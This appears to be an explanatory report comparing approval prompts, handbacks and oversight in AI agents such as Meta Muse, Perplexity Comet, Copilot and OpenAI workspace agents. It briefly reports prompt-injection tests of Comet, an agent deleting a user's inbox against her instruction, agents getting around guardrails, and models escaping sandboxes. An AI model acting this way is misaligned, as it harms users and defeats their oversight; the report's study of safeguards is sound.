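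Plan approval has a larger role when Gemini makes phone calls. Gemini can call several US businesses at once to compare quotes, book appointments or negotiate bills. The user approves a call plan before it dials, and Google has it identify itself as an AI and withhold payment details. Newsroom America recounts Woodward's example, in which Gemini called two car dealerships, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and added it to the calendar in under five minutes.

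A website will usually wait while the user considers a confirmation prompt, but a receptionist offering Friday's last appointment over the phone may not. For Gemini to book during the call, the plan must already specify which days, prices and extra services the user would accept. The user gets a summary and a full transcript afterwards, which should show whether Gemini booked the wrong day, but the user may then have to call the dealership to change it.

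## Meta Muse, Perplexity Comet and Microsoft's consumer Copilot

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September 2026, two months before OpenAI and Google added their new payment systems. Muse works on a computer in Meta's cloud, and people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Most uses are free, and paid plans let people do more. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and Microsoft's Copilot actions both date from 2025 and work largely on the user's computer.

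### How Muse decides when to ask

Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a second agent called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer as Muse but separately from it. It can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sentinel is an automated reviewer like the one in Anthropic's Auto mode, but Meta's launch descriptions don't mention any way for users to switch Muse to a mode like Skip.

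*What is Meta Muse?* (2026), by the software company eesel, summarizes Meta's technical account. Sentinel tracks whether a request to the internet has touched the user's private data. If it has, the request loses any automatic approval and Sentinel asks the user. For example, Muse may be able to search for a birthday dinner restaurant without asking, but if it has read a guest's email about an allergy and is about to enter the allergy in a booking form, Sentinel should ask first. The same rule should help in OpenAI's example, where a planted comment sends an agent looking for a password reset code. Even if Muse followed the comment, Sentinel should stop it from sending the code out without the user's approval.

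The approval request appears in the app's own interface, not in the conversation with Muse, and the user's answer goes straight to Sentinel, so text on a web page saying the user has already agreed can't count as approval. This also addresses the failure in the OpenClaw inbox deletion, where the agent ignored an instruction that its user, Meta employee Summer Yue, gave in conversation.

In its summary, eesel doesn't say whether Muse or Sentinel writes the question. If Muse does, it could repeat its own errors in the question, as Operator could.

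### What Muse may do through connected accounts

Users choose which accounts to connect and how much Muse can do in each. For example, they can let it read email but not send it. They can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios, and Muse can then carry out lower-risk tasks without asking again if users have already authorized them.

Once the user has connected an account, Muse can read and remember a good deal without being asked. It also makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details the user mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. In another, it remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending them dinner invitations.

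Meta is less clear about whether Muse still asks before each email once a user has given it permission to send them. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase", which suggests that it asks about each message. But Meta also describes sending as a permission the user can grant, and a permission limited to a period would have little purpose if every message still needed approval. Meta's launch announcement gives only those two examples of sensitive actions and doesn't list lower-risk actions.

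The difference matters most for negotiations, which Meta advertises. Selling a car may take twenty messages to several buyers. If Muse asks for approval before sending each one, the user saves little effort. If one approval covers the whole exchange, Muse could agree to a price or collection time that the user has never seen. A user can reduce this risk by stating the lowest acceptable price at the start and asking to approve any final offer, though Muse then has to recognize which offer is final.

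Muse keeps a record of what it has done and what it plans to do. The list of planned actions lets the user object early, but unlike plan approval, it doesn't make Muse wait for an answer.

### Too many questions

Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them reflexively. In the earlier model, fewer questions can be safer. If Muse asks about 95% of its harmful errors but a user tired of questions notices only half of those, the prompts prevent 47.5% of the harm. If Muse asks about only 80% of its harmful errors and the user, with fewer requests to read, notices 80% of those, the prompts prevent 64%. The result depends on which questions Meta removes. Removing requests that never involve an error does no harm, but removing the one about a wrong recipient could do a lot.

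Early experience suggests that Muse is fairly cautious by default. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) reports that the BBC's technology editor used it for a week before its UK launch on 24 November. Muse asked for permission before every action, which the editor found reassuring but annoying. Giving it more freedom in the settings reduced the requests. Muse also wrote replies that the editor found embarrassing, a kind of mistake users can catch by reading a message before approving it. This evidence comes from one person's week of use, which excluded work accounts.

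The setting that makes Muse less annoying would therefore also leave more of these judgments to Sentinel. UK regulators advise people to find out how much an agent can do without asking, and say they can start with its most limited mode. They also advise checking whether each permission covers one task or continues afterwards, and reviewing it periodically. People can follow this advice without watching the agent, but they have to keep following it after the agent is no longer new to them.

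The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, told Meta before the launch that users must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that covers the user experience as well as the technology. The monitoring could eventually show how people answer Muse's questions, which Meta's launch announcement doesn't address.

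### Passwords and payments in Muse

Users can type a password directly into Muse's browser, and Meta says the model can't see it. The password goes into secure storage, and Muse handles only a stand-in for it. This protects the password but doesn't limit what Muse can do in the account after signing in. That depends on the permissions and on Sentinel.

The user must approve each purchase, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method the user has saved in Link. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. According to eesel, the card is tied to one shop and one amount and is valid only briefly, so a thief could do little with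 its number.

Approving an order can still be a lot of work. Some UK shops let users link their accounts so that Muse can repeat their usual order. A weekly grocery order might contain forty items, and a user who glances at the total would miss a wrong brand or a doubled quantity.

Link's protection for eligible purchases includes free returns and cover for lost or damaged items. Someone who approves the wrong shoes may therefore be able to send them back at no cost, but they still have to notice the mistake and arrange the return.

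### Leaving Muse to work

Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. A standing request, such as looking for a gift, can continue for days after the conversation that started it. GeekRadar, citing Meta's help page, reports that users can open a view of the browser to follow the work, take over the browser or stop the task.

Google and OpenAI both tell users to stop a task that looks suspicious. Meta's launch announcement describes what users can control, but it doesn't include this advice or list any warning signs. Meta thus avoids asking people to watch an agent that it promotes for working while they are away, but someone who relies on the announcement has no reason to open the browser view unless Muse asks for something.

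Such a user depends heavily on Sentinel. Before the launch, Meta's own staff reported that the agent had got around guardrails and exposed users' photos, according to *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026), an agency report published by TechCentral. Those reports concern pre-release versions, so they don't show how often the public product fails. Meta now offers up to $130,000 for a working prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests that it expects some attacks to get through.

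Muse also hands tasks it can't finish back to the user. In the BBC's test, it found train tickets but couldn't book them through the cheaper app the editor normally used, so it told the editor to book them. Amazon has blocked Muse from its marketplace.

### Comet in the user's own browser

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. Its assistant works in the same browser as the user, so it can open any site where the user is already signed in, without pausing for a password.

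In August 2025, the security company Guardio tested whether Comet would buy from a fraudulent shop. In some runs the assistant refused or asked the user to finish the checkout, and in others it completed the order with the address and card saved in the browser. A user who had seen it stop at one checkout could therefore have wrongly expected it to stop at the next.

The same month, Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a weakness in how Comet handled text on web pages. Perplexity had already tried to fix it, but Brave found the first fix incomplete. Brave recommended that browsers always involve the user in sensitive actions, regardless of the model's assessment of the request, and that they keep agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

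Perplexity described its revised protections in October 2025. Classifiers check page content for planted instructions, and the system reminds the model to keep to the user's request. Comet also requires the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying something, and notifies the user when it blocks a suspected attack. These protections follow Brave's first recommendation more closely than its second, because the assistant still works in the user's signed-in browser.

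Comet notifies users of attacks it has caught. Users may see no sign of an attack it misses unless the attack leads to an action on the sensitive list, which Comet asks them to confirm. Reading a private page isn't an obvious candidate for that list, although it can be the first step in a leak.

Perplexity also began to offer background assistants, initially to subscribers on its most expensive plan. They can handle several tasks while the user does something else, and a dashboard shows their progress. A user can easily see on the dashboard that a task is stuck, but would have to open the task to notice a mistake.

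### Copilot in Edge and Windows

Microsoft offers consumers two kinds of Copilot action, separate from the agents that companies build in Copilot Studio. One works on websites in the Edge browser, and the other works with programs and files in Windows. Both began as previews in October 2025.

In Edge, users mainly chose when Copilot had to ask before using a website. Under the default setting, Balanced, it could act on sites on Microsoft's trusted list but had to ask before using others. Under Strict, it asked for every site. These settings resemble the website permissions in OpenAI's cloud browser and share their limitation, since approving a site doesn't make what strangers have written on it safe. Microsoft said in July 2025 that users would later be able to let Copilot use their browsing history and saved credentials for tasks such as booking.

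In Windows, Copilot works in an *agent workspace*, a separate desktop session with its own user account. The user can keep using the computer while Copilot works, follow its progress and take control. The separate account lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and give the agent fewer rights.

The agent still needs files to be useful. According to Microsoft's support page on these features, as of December 2025, it could request access to six personal folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Users could choose to always allow access, have the agent ask each time, or refuse. They couldn't pick individual folders from the six, so someone who wanted Copilot to sort holiday photos also had to give it access to Documents, where they might keep tax returns. Moving sensitive files elsewhere would help, but few people are likely to think of that while answering the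 prompt.

The setting that enables the workspace was off by default, and Microsoft attached a warning advising people to turn it on only if they understood the security implications. Microsoft warned that agents could make things up, and that text hidden in a document or on the screen could lead them to leak data or install malicious software.

Only an administrator could turn the setting on, but doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer. On a family PC, a parent might read the warning and someone else might later ask Copilot to work through a folder of downloads.

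Microsoft has since worked on stronger containment. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a June post for developers, lists small virtual machines among its plans. These would use the computer's hardware to isolate agents and would suit those that process sensitive data. Microsoft's reason for the extra barrier is that language models are getting better at escaping from software sandboxes. Containment limits the damage an agent can do outside its workspace, but it doesn't stop Copilot from deleting a photo the user wanted to keep from a folder it was allowed to change.

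The table compares the three products. The Comet and Copilot columns describe the products as of late 2025, and both may have changed since.

| | Muse | Comet | Copilot in Edge and Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documents | September and November 2026 | October 2025 | July to December 2025 |
| When the user must approve | Before purchases, email and other sensitive actions | Before sensitive actions such as purchases and email | Before Copilot uses some websites or personal folders |
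| Sign-ins | The user enters a password once, hidden from the model | The assistant uses the browser's open sessions | Microsoft planned optional use of saved credentials in Edge |
| When the user turns to something else | Work continues in the cloud | Background assistants continue | Windows tasks continue in the agent workspace |
| What the user is told about risk | No warning signs in the launch announcement | A notification when Comet blocks a suspected attack | A warning about errors and planted text before the Windows feature is switched on |

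## Workplace agents: when someone else sets the rules

A person who uses Muse or Claude in Chrome at home usually chooses the permissions, starts the task and answers the agent's questions. At work, up to four people can share these duties. An *administrator* decides which agents and apps the company allows. A *builder* (Microsoft's "maker" and Amazon's "developer") writes the agent's instructions, connects it to accounts and sets when it must ask. A colleague starts a run, and a named *reviewer* may answer the agent's questions, so the person best placed to spot a mistake may never be asked about it.

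### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI released workspace agents in April 2026 as a research preview for its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans. They do a team's repetitive work, such as qualifying sales leads or following up on meetings. People can run them in ChatGPT or Slack, schedule them, or have another program start them.

According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026, current as of 29 April), administrators decide who may run, build and publish agents. They also choose which apps agents can use and, for some apps, whether agents can make changes or only read. These limits apply to everyone, much as Google's enterprise policies for Chrome block a website for every employee.

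Within those limits, the builder decides when the agent asks for approval. In the late September 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the default for *write actions*, which send, edit, post or delete something, is "Always ask". For some apps, the builder can switch them to "Never ask" or write a custom rule for particular actions. The builder's choice applies to every colleague who runs the agent, whereas users set ChatGPT's personal app permissions for themselves.

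The person who starts a run has much less control. Someone with "Can chat" access can read the agent's instructions and see its tools, but can't change them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether they can also see the approval settings. Those settings may change, because the owner can invite editors, who can reconfigure supported apps and publish new versions. A prompt that a colleague has answered for months might therefore stop appearing.

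The builder also chooses whether each person signs in with their own account (an *end-user account*) or everyone shares one connection (an *agent-owned account*). For a shared connection, OpenAI recommends a service account (one set up for the agent rather than for an employee) with only the access the job requires. If the builder connects a personal account instead, colleagues may be able to read the builder's data and act in the builder's name.

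Agents in Slack must use shared connections because, as OpenAI explains, Slack can't pause a run for each person to sign in. A builder can also have the agent respond to every message in a channel. Just by posting there, a colleague could then start a run that uses an account they have never seen.

### One email under both settings

Suppose a sales manager builds an agent that reads the notes from a customer call, prepares a quote and emails it. A sales representative runs it in ChatGPT after speaking to Anna Berg. The agent picks the wrong contact and addresses the quote, including a confidential discount, to Anna Bergman at a competing firm.

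Under "Always ask", the agent asks the representative to approve the email before sending it. The representative was on the call and so is well placed to catch the mistake, but still has to read the address. Under "Never ask", the email goes out immediately. The representative may notice the wrong name afterwards, but only the administrator and the manager could have prevented the mistake, through choices they made before the run.

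| Person | Under "Always ask" | Under "Never ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Could have stopped agents from sending email or limited the recipients | The same |
| Builder (the manager) | Could have limited the recipients | The same, and could have kept the approval step |
| Person running the agent (the representative) | Can refuse the email when asked | Will probably find out afterwards |

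OpenAI describes no separate reviewer for these approvals. In terms of the earlier model, the builder now largely determines *c*, the share of harmful errors the agent asks about, and the representative determines *d*, the share they notice. "Never ask" sets *c* to zero for the actions it covers.

A builder who wants fewer prompts can limit the damage an agent might do with a *connector action constraint*, a rule about what the agent may ask an app to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent can send email only to addresses at a single domain, such as the company's own. This works well for an agent that writes to colleagues, but the sales agent writes to many companies. The manager would have to allow many more domains, and Anna Bergman's employer might be among them as another customer.

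Constraints also don't filter what an app sends back. A builder can prevent the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return a message that contains it. The builder describes each constraint in ordinary language and the software generates the rule, so the builder must also check that the rule matches the description.

The choice of account affects who discovers the mistake. If the agent used the representative's mailbox, the representative would receive Anna Bergman's puzzled reply, and the quote should appear among their sent messages. If it used the manager's, the reply would go to someone who wasn't on the call and may not know the agent had run.

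Administrators on Enterprise and Edu plans can reconstruct the run from logs. OpenAI aims to make 99% of log entries available within 30 minutes of the event, which may be fast enough to warn the customer but not to stop the email. OpenAI also tells administrators that, before many people start using agents that can write to outside systems, they should define how their organization will review, approve and reverse the agents' changes.

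On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added *team tasks*, recurring jobs that several colleagues maintain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, authorized teammates can review the results and update the instructions, so the task doesn't depend on one person. But if five people can check the weekly project update, each may assume that another has done it.

### Copilot Studio: an email to the maker

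Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for companies that build their own agents. Its computer use tool, which clicks and types on a Windows machine, became generally available on 13 May 2026 (Lazrek, 2026, *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*). In the late-April version of its main guide, Microsoft says the tool works best for agents that run in the background without a user, for example to copy invoices into a form.

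The agent can refer a run to a person when it detects instructions that may be intended to manipulate it, when a required value is missing, or when the task could mean several things, according to Microsoft's mid-June FAQ. In each case, the model has to recognize the problem. Microsoft warns that the agent may not ask when a person would want it to, and may ask when there is no need.

Microsoft also warns that these requests don't enforce a company's own rules. If a maker writes "ask before submitting an invoice over $5,000", the agent may submit one without asking. Microsoft tells companies to also rely on restricted accounts, isolated machines and lists of permitted websites. These safeguards matter because the tool succeeds on only about 80% of web tasks and about 35% of tasks in desktop programs.

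Makers can also discourage the agent from asking questions. Microsoft's advice on writing instructions includes "No need to ask for permission," and its sample invoice task tells the agent to submit the form with "no confirmation needed." These phrases have much the same purpose as OpenAI's "Never ask," but they are instructions to the model, so the agent might still ask.

When the agent asks, the request arrives as an Outlook email. The 7 May version of Microsoft's page on human supervision, from just before general availability, lists the email's contents: the names of the agent and the tool, a link to the run, a deadline, and a text box for the answer. To confirm an action, the reviewer types "Yes" and selects "Submit". The list doesn't include a screenshot, so a reviewer who wants to check the invoice first has to open the run. They can also answer from there, unless an administrator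 has turned off the detailed activity panel.

The email may not reach the right person. The maker can name reviewers in the settings, but Microsoft says on the same page that only the maker receives the requests. If the agent uses the credentials of the person running it, the request goes to whoever set up the connection, provided they are also a named reviewer. According to the April guide, a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see its activity and so can't judge the request properly.

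Emailing the agent's maker about a missing value causes little trouble when the maker also runs the agent. But suppose a finance clerk starts an invoice agent that a colleague built. The clerk knows which invoice is involved and can see the run, but the email goes to the colleague. Microsoft may have changed this since May, but a company could easily check by having someone other than the maker start a test run with a missing value.

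If nobody answers, the run stays paused until the deadline in the email, then stops. The agent doesn't take the step it asked about, so not answering has the same effect as refusing. But stopping doesn't undo the earlier steps. One of Microsoft's sample tasks adds five bicycle parts to an inventory system. If the agent asked about the third part while the maker was on holiday, the inventory would have only two of the five, and someone who restarted the task might enter those two again.

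Signing in doesn't necessarily require a person either, because the maker can store passwords for the tool to use. By default, the agent also connects to the Windows machine with the maker's credentials, and Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent can then act there with the maker's access. Reviewers shouldn't send passwords in their answers, even if the agent asks, because company systems may keep the answers where other people can read them.

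Microsoft plans a firmer approval step. In a roadmap entry dated 1 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) describes a switch, then still in development, that lets makers require approval before an agent runs a particular tool, such as one that sends email or processes payments. A person can approve the action once, approve it for the rest of the session, or deny it, and the requirement applies regardless of the agent's instructions. This should work well for email, because each message would prompt a request. It may work less well for computer use if Microsoft counts a whole run as one use of the tool, since the person would then approve the invoice task before the agent had filled in the amount.

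### Amazon Nova Act: the developer builds the handback

Amazon Nova Act, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, is a set of tools for automating work in web browsers. Developers combine Python code with commands in ordinary language, such as sorting hotels by customer rating. As of late July 2026, AWS says on its responsible-use page that Nova Act automatically escalates to humans when it can't resolve something or when asked to.

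That depends on the developer having prepared for it. The August 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) explains that human involvement is "not provided as a managed AWS service" and that developers have to add it to their own workflows. They can use two patterns:

- *Human approval* shows a reviewer a screenshot on a web page and asks them to approve, reject or choose from a list. AWS suggests it for expense reports and for checking data before the agent submits it.
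- *UI takeover* streams the agent's live browser to a person, who can then use the mouse and keyboard, for example to solve a CAPTCHA or enter a security code.

The screenshot lets a reviewer check the amount in the request against the amount on the page.

AWS's public documentation, *Nova Act SDK*, explains that the developer must write a function to use either pattern. When the agent needs approval, Nova Act calls that function with a message. The function must reach a person, collect an answer and return it. AWS defines the form of the answer and leaves the rest to the developer.

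Developers can save some of this work by installing AWS's Human Intervention Service in their company's AWS account. It alerts supervisors by Slack or email, collects their answers and shows waiting requests on a dashboard. Developers still have to decide when the agent should involve a person and how long it should wait for an answer.

AWS asks people not to touch the browser while a command is running, because the model gets no record of their changes. A developer who sees a mistake while working interactively can instead press Ctrl+X, which stops the agent and keeps the browser open. Supervisors of a deployed workflow depend on whatever stop control the developer has given them.

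Developers also decide whether the agent can spend money unsupervised. Microsoft says its computer use tool isn't intended for financial transactions. AWS, however, lists purchases among Nova Act's common uses, "from product selection through payment completion", and suggests using the agent for recurring orders. One of AWS's sample commands tells the agent to stop at the customer details or payment page when booking a hotel. Another tells it to complete the booking and return the hotel's address. A company that copies the second example without adding an approval step won't see the booking until the agent has made it.

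### When nobody answers

The person a workplace agent asks may be in a meeting, off shift or on holiday. The three companies handle this differently.

| Product and date of documents | Who receives the request | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents, April and September 2026 | Presumably the person running the agent in ChatGPT; not specified for scheduled runs | No time limit or outcome specified |
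| Copilot Studio computer use, April to June 2026 | Usually the maker, by email | The run stays paused, then stops at the deadline |
| Amazon Nova Act, August 2026 | Whoever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer has programmed |

Microsoft's design allows for an absent reviewer. The work may remain unfinished, but the agent doesn't treat the lack of an answer as permission.

AWS leaves this choice to developers. It advises them to set suitable time limits, which might be longer for a sign-in than for a CAPTCHA, and to handle timeouts and rejections "gracefully". A developer could follow that advice by stopping the run or asking a second supervisor. But they could write a function that returns an approval when time runs out, and AWS's guide doesn't warn against this.

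The difference can be large. Suppose people answer a share *p* of requests in time and notice a share *d* of the errors in the requests they answer. If unanswered requests stop the run, the company prevents

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *d*

of the harm from errors the agent asks about. If the agent carries on instead, the company prevents only *p* × *d*. With *p* at 60% and *d* at 50%, stopping prevents 70% of the harm and carrying on prevents 30%. However, stopping also blocks 40% of the correct actions that needed approval, so a developer whose manager complains about late orders has a reason to choose the riskier rule.

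OpenAI's default seems designed for situations where someone is available. This is reasonable in a ChatGPT conversation, where the person who started the run is probably still at the screen. It fits less well when a run is scheduled for 3 a.m. or started by another program. That program receives only an acknowledgment that the run is queued, with no run number and no way to retrieve the agent's response, so it can't easily detect that the agent is waiting for approval.

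If the sales agent runs overnight and stops to wait for approval, the quotes don't go out, and the manager may first learn of it from a customer. Choosing "Never ask" is the quickest fix, but it removes the representative's chance to catch an email addressed to the wrong Anna. Where the email app allows a custom rule, the manager could instead let the agent save drafts without asking but still require approval to send them. The representative could then check the quotes and send them in the morning.

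## Which situations come back to the user, and how much watching is assumed

When a task involves a payment, the user answers a question in Muse and completes the checkout page in Chrome's auto browse. Claude in Chrome doesn't make payments, according to its permissions guide. The products differ as much on most other steps, so a user who knows how one product behaves can easily misjudge another.

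The table compares five products in nine situations. *Confirms* means the agent asks and then does the step itself, *hands over* means the user does the step, and *refuses* means the agent won't take part. "Not specified" means only that the vendor's help pages or announcements don't cover the situation, so the agent may still stop.

| Situation | ChatGPT cloud browser (November 2026) | Claude in Chrome, Auto (November 2026) | Chrome auto browse (August 2026) | Muse (September to November 2026) | Copilot Studio computer use (April to June 2026) |
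|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Hands over, through a secure form | Proceeds in open sessions; 1Password can fill in a login | Proceeds in open sessions; confirms before first using saved passwords | Hands over; the user types the password once | Proceeds with passwords the maker has stored |
| Payment | Confirms, on sites where it can pay | Refuses, according to the permissions guide | Hands over | Confirms | Outside the intended use |
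| Sending or publishing | Confirms if the step is consequential | Automated reviewer | Confirms before sending | Confirms before email, though a broader permission may replace this | Proceeds unless it follows an instruction to ask |
| Deletion | Confirms if hard to reverse | Confirms if permanent | Confirms changes to the user's data | Not specified | Proceeds unless it follows an instruction to ask |
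| Sensitive sites | Confirms before any new site | Confirms for financial sites; refuses adult and piracy sites | Confirms for highly sensitive financial or health data | Not specified | The company can limit the sites |
| CAPTCHA | Not specified | Refuses | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Unclear instructions | Pauses for information | Not specified for Auto | Shows a plan and may ask a question | Not specified | Emails a human reviewer |
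| Stuck agent | Hands over | After a block, tries a safer route or asks | Hands over | Returns the task | Emails a human reviewer if a value is missing |
| Suspected attack | Automated reviewer checks sign-in requests | Automated reviewer | Limits the agent to relevant sites and actions | Automated reviewer | Emails a human reviewer |

The four consumer products come closest to agreeing on payment, since none of them is supposed to spend money without the user. They agree less about messages. Google has Gemini ask before it sends one, while Claude in Auto normally leaves the decision to the automated reviewer. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before steps that are hard to reverse, but its examples, a booking and a payment, don't include messages. Emails are hard to unsend, so ChatGPT should ask before sending one, but a short enquiry through a shop's contact form might not count as hard to reverse.

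Deletion is the case where it is least clear whether Muse will check with the user, because neither of Meta's two examples of sensitive actions covers it. According to Fast Company Middle East, Sentinel is meant to keep Muse's actions from reaching the internet unless they meet certain privacy thresholds. Deleting a folder of photos from a connected account reveals nothing to anyone, so a privacy test might allow it.

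Even one vendor's documents can contradict each other. Anthropic's November permissions guide lets Claude enter potentially sensitive information into a website with the user's permission, but the late November version of its safety page lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do. Someone who asks Claude to fill in a doctor's registration form can't tell from these pages whether it will ask for permission or refuse.

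Suppose a user asks each consumer product to cancel a gym membership on the gym's website. On the first visit, ChatGPT's cloud browser would ask to open the site, then ask the user to sign in, and then ask the user to confirm the cancellation. Auto browse would show a plan and should ask again before submitting the form. Muse would need a password, and might or might not treat the cancellation as sensitive. Claude in Auto could finish without asking anything if the user is already signed in on the browser it uses, because the action matches the request.

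More questions don't necessarily protect the user better, though. Only the last of ChatGPT's three questions could alert the user that ChatGPT is about to cancel the family membership instead of the individual one.

### Why a step comes back

Most handbacks happen because the action is risky, the agent can't do it, or an outside party requires a human. OpenAI covers all three in one answer on its help page: ChatGPT may restrict an action, it may not support a sign-in or transaction step, and a site may block automated access.

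When an agent hands back a step because it is risky, the agent could do the step itself, and the user judges whether it should. The vendor decides which actions count as risky and can revise that decision, as Anthropic did when it began to let Claude delete email permanently with the user's approval. Users can often change which steps come back to them, too, by choosing a different permission mode or allowing a site in advance. These handbacks are therefore the easiest to remove, even though they protect the user most directly.

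An agent that can't continue needs the user to step in, for example to supply a missing account number or operate a menu the agent can't open. This should happen less often as the products improve. The cloud browser stopped at every sign-in page in July 2026 but could get past many of them by late August. A user who takes over from a stuck agent should also check what it has already entered, because the mistake that stopped it may have come several steps earlier.

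When an outside party requires a person to complete a step, neither a better model nor a more permissive setting removes that requirement. In a statement of 11 November, United (2026) gives the example of flight check-in, where a human must acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. An agent hasn't seen the bags. It could ask the user and tick the box after a yes, but the airline couldn't know that anyone had answered. If the agent hands over the page, the passenger makes the statement directly.

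CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and they are meant to keep an agent out even if it can solve them. Anthropic prohibits Claude from bypassing them. OpenAI had Operator hand them to the user, and AWS suggests that developers do the same with Nova Act. When a user solves a CAPTCHA for an agent, the website still lets a program in, because the agent does everything that follows.

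Agents don't always explain why they return a task to the user. If an agent reports only that it couldn't complete a booking, the user doesn't know whether to approve something, fix something or give up on that website.

### Websites that turn agents away

In autumn 2026, several large companies stopped outside agents from using their customers' accounts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse users saw a popup that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use."

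Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. The complaint about credentials doesn't contradict Meta's description, since Meta's system can store a password without the model ever reading it.

The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to sign in as its clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told financial advisers on 28 October that Schwab might see a particular agent try 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Wurster concluded that few clients want to give agents their credentials. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the attempts it recognizes, and some agents look like ordinary browsers.

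JPMorgan Chase also blocks outside agents from acting for its retail customers, and Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits. Robinhood, another brokerage, instead announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each transaction. Schwab does let some clients trade through AI models, but it controls the connections and doesn't let the models move money. Whether an agent can make a trade, and whether the user sees it first, therefore depends on the broker as well as the agent.

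United is restricting agents in its own app and website and through travel agencies and aggregators, so a customer may not be able to get around the rule by sending the agent to another booking site. Besides the check-in question, United cites unintended purchases, account changes and use of frequent-flyer miles. Agent vendors try to prevent these mistakes with confirmation prompts, but United evidently doesn't want to rely on those prompts.

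These companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalization on its shopping pages, United promotes its own app in the same statement, and Schwab is introducing its own AI assistant. Their safety concerns may still be sincere, but a block isn't evidence that the agent was about to do harm.

When a website blocks an agent, the user usually has to take over the whole task instead of a single step. OpenAI advises users to try another website or open the page in their own browser. Some blocks are accidental, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has published guidance to help businesses let ChatGPT's agents through their firewalls. A block can also stop a task that used to work. Someone who relied on Muse to reorder cat food from Amazon had to notice in September that the order hadn't gone through.

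On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, overturned a March order that had temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The court found that Amazon, which is suing Perplexity over the agent, was unlikely to win its computer-hacking claim (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It also held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin.

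### How much watching each product assumes

A handback only works if the user is there to receive it. The products assume four levels of supervision:

- *Constant watching*: the user follows each step and can spot a problem without a signal.
- *Presence nearby*: the user stays at or near the screen but may be doing something else between steps.
- *Response to a notification*: the user can leave and must answer when the agent asks.
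- *Review afterwards*: the user checks the finished work.

Watching an agent constantly is like a driver's duty at SAE Level 2, and responding to a notification is like a fallback-ready user's duty at Level 3. The next table compares the level each interface is built for with what the vendor asks of users in writing.

| Product and mode | Level the interface assumes | What the written advice asks for | Do they agree? |
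|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, sensitive sites (to mid-2026) | Presence nearby, enforced by watch mode | Constant watching | Partly |
| ChatGPT agent, other sites (to mid-2026) | Response to a notification | Constant watching | No |
| ChatGPT cloud browser (November 2026) | Response to a notification | Stopping the task if it opens the wrong site, which takes constant watching | No |
| Dots (December 2026) | Response to a notification | Choosing limits and reviewing the work | Yes |
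| Claude in Chrome, Manual (November 2026) | Presence nearby | Review of each proposed action | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome, Auto (November 2026) | Response to a notification | Presence nearby for work with real consequences; an immediate stop if Claude behaves suspiciously | No |
| Claude in Chrome, Skip (November 2026) | Review afterwards, apart from a few questions | Complete trust in everything involved; the same immediate stop | No |
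| Claude Cowork, scheduled tasks (October 2026) | Review afterwards | Review after every run | Yes |
| Claude's computer use on the desktop (November 2026) | Response to a notification | Constant watching, particularly at first | No |
| Chrome auto browse (August 2026) | Response to a notification | Constant watching, above all during important tasks | No |
| Gemini Spark (August 2026) | Response to a notification | Regular checks for requests | Partly |
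| Muse (September to November 2026) | Response to a notification | Nothing about watching in the launch announcement | No conflict |
| OpenAI workspace agents, "Never ask" (September 2026) | Review afterwards | A company process for reviewing and reversing changes | Yes |
| Copilot Studio computer use (April to June 2026) | Response to an email | Restricted accounts, machines and websites | Yes |

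None of these interfaces enforces the written advice to watch constantly, even in watch mode. Google's original Project Mariner, which tied up the user's browser while it worked, came closest.

Vendors understandably write advice that is stricter than what the interface requires, because their safeguards miss some errors that a user who is watching might catch. But following this advice means giving up the main benefit of the product.

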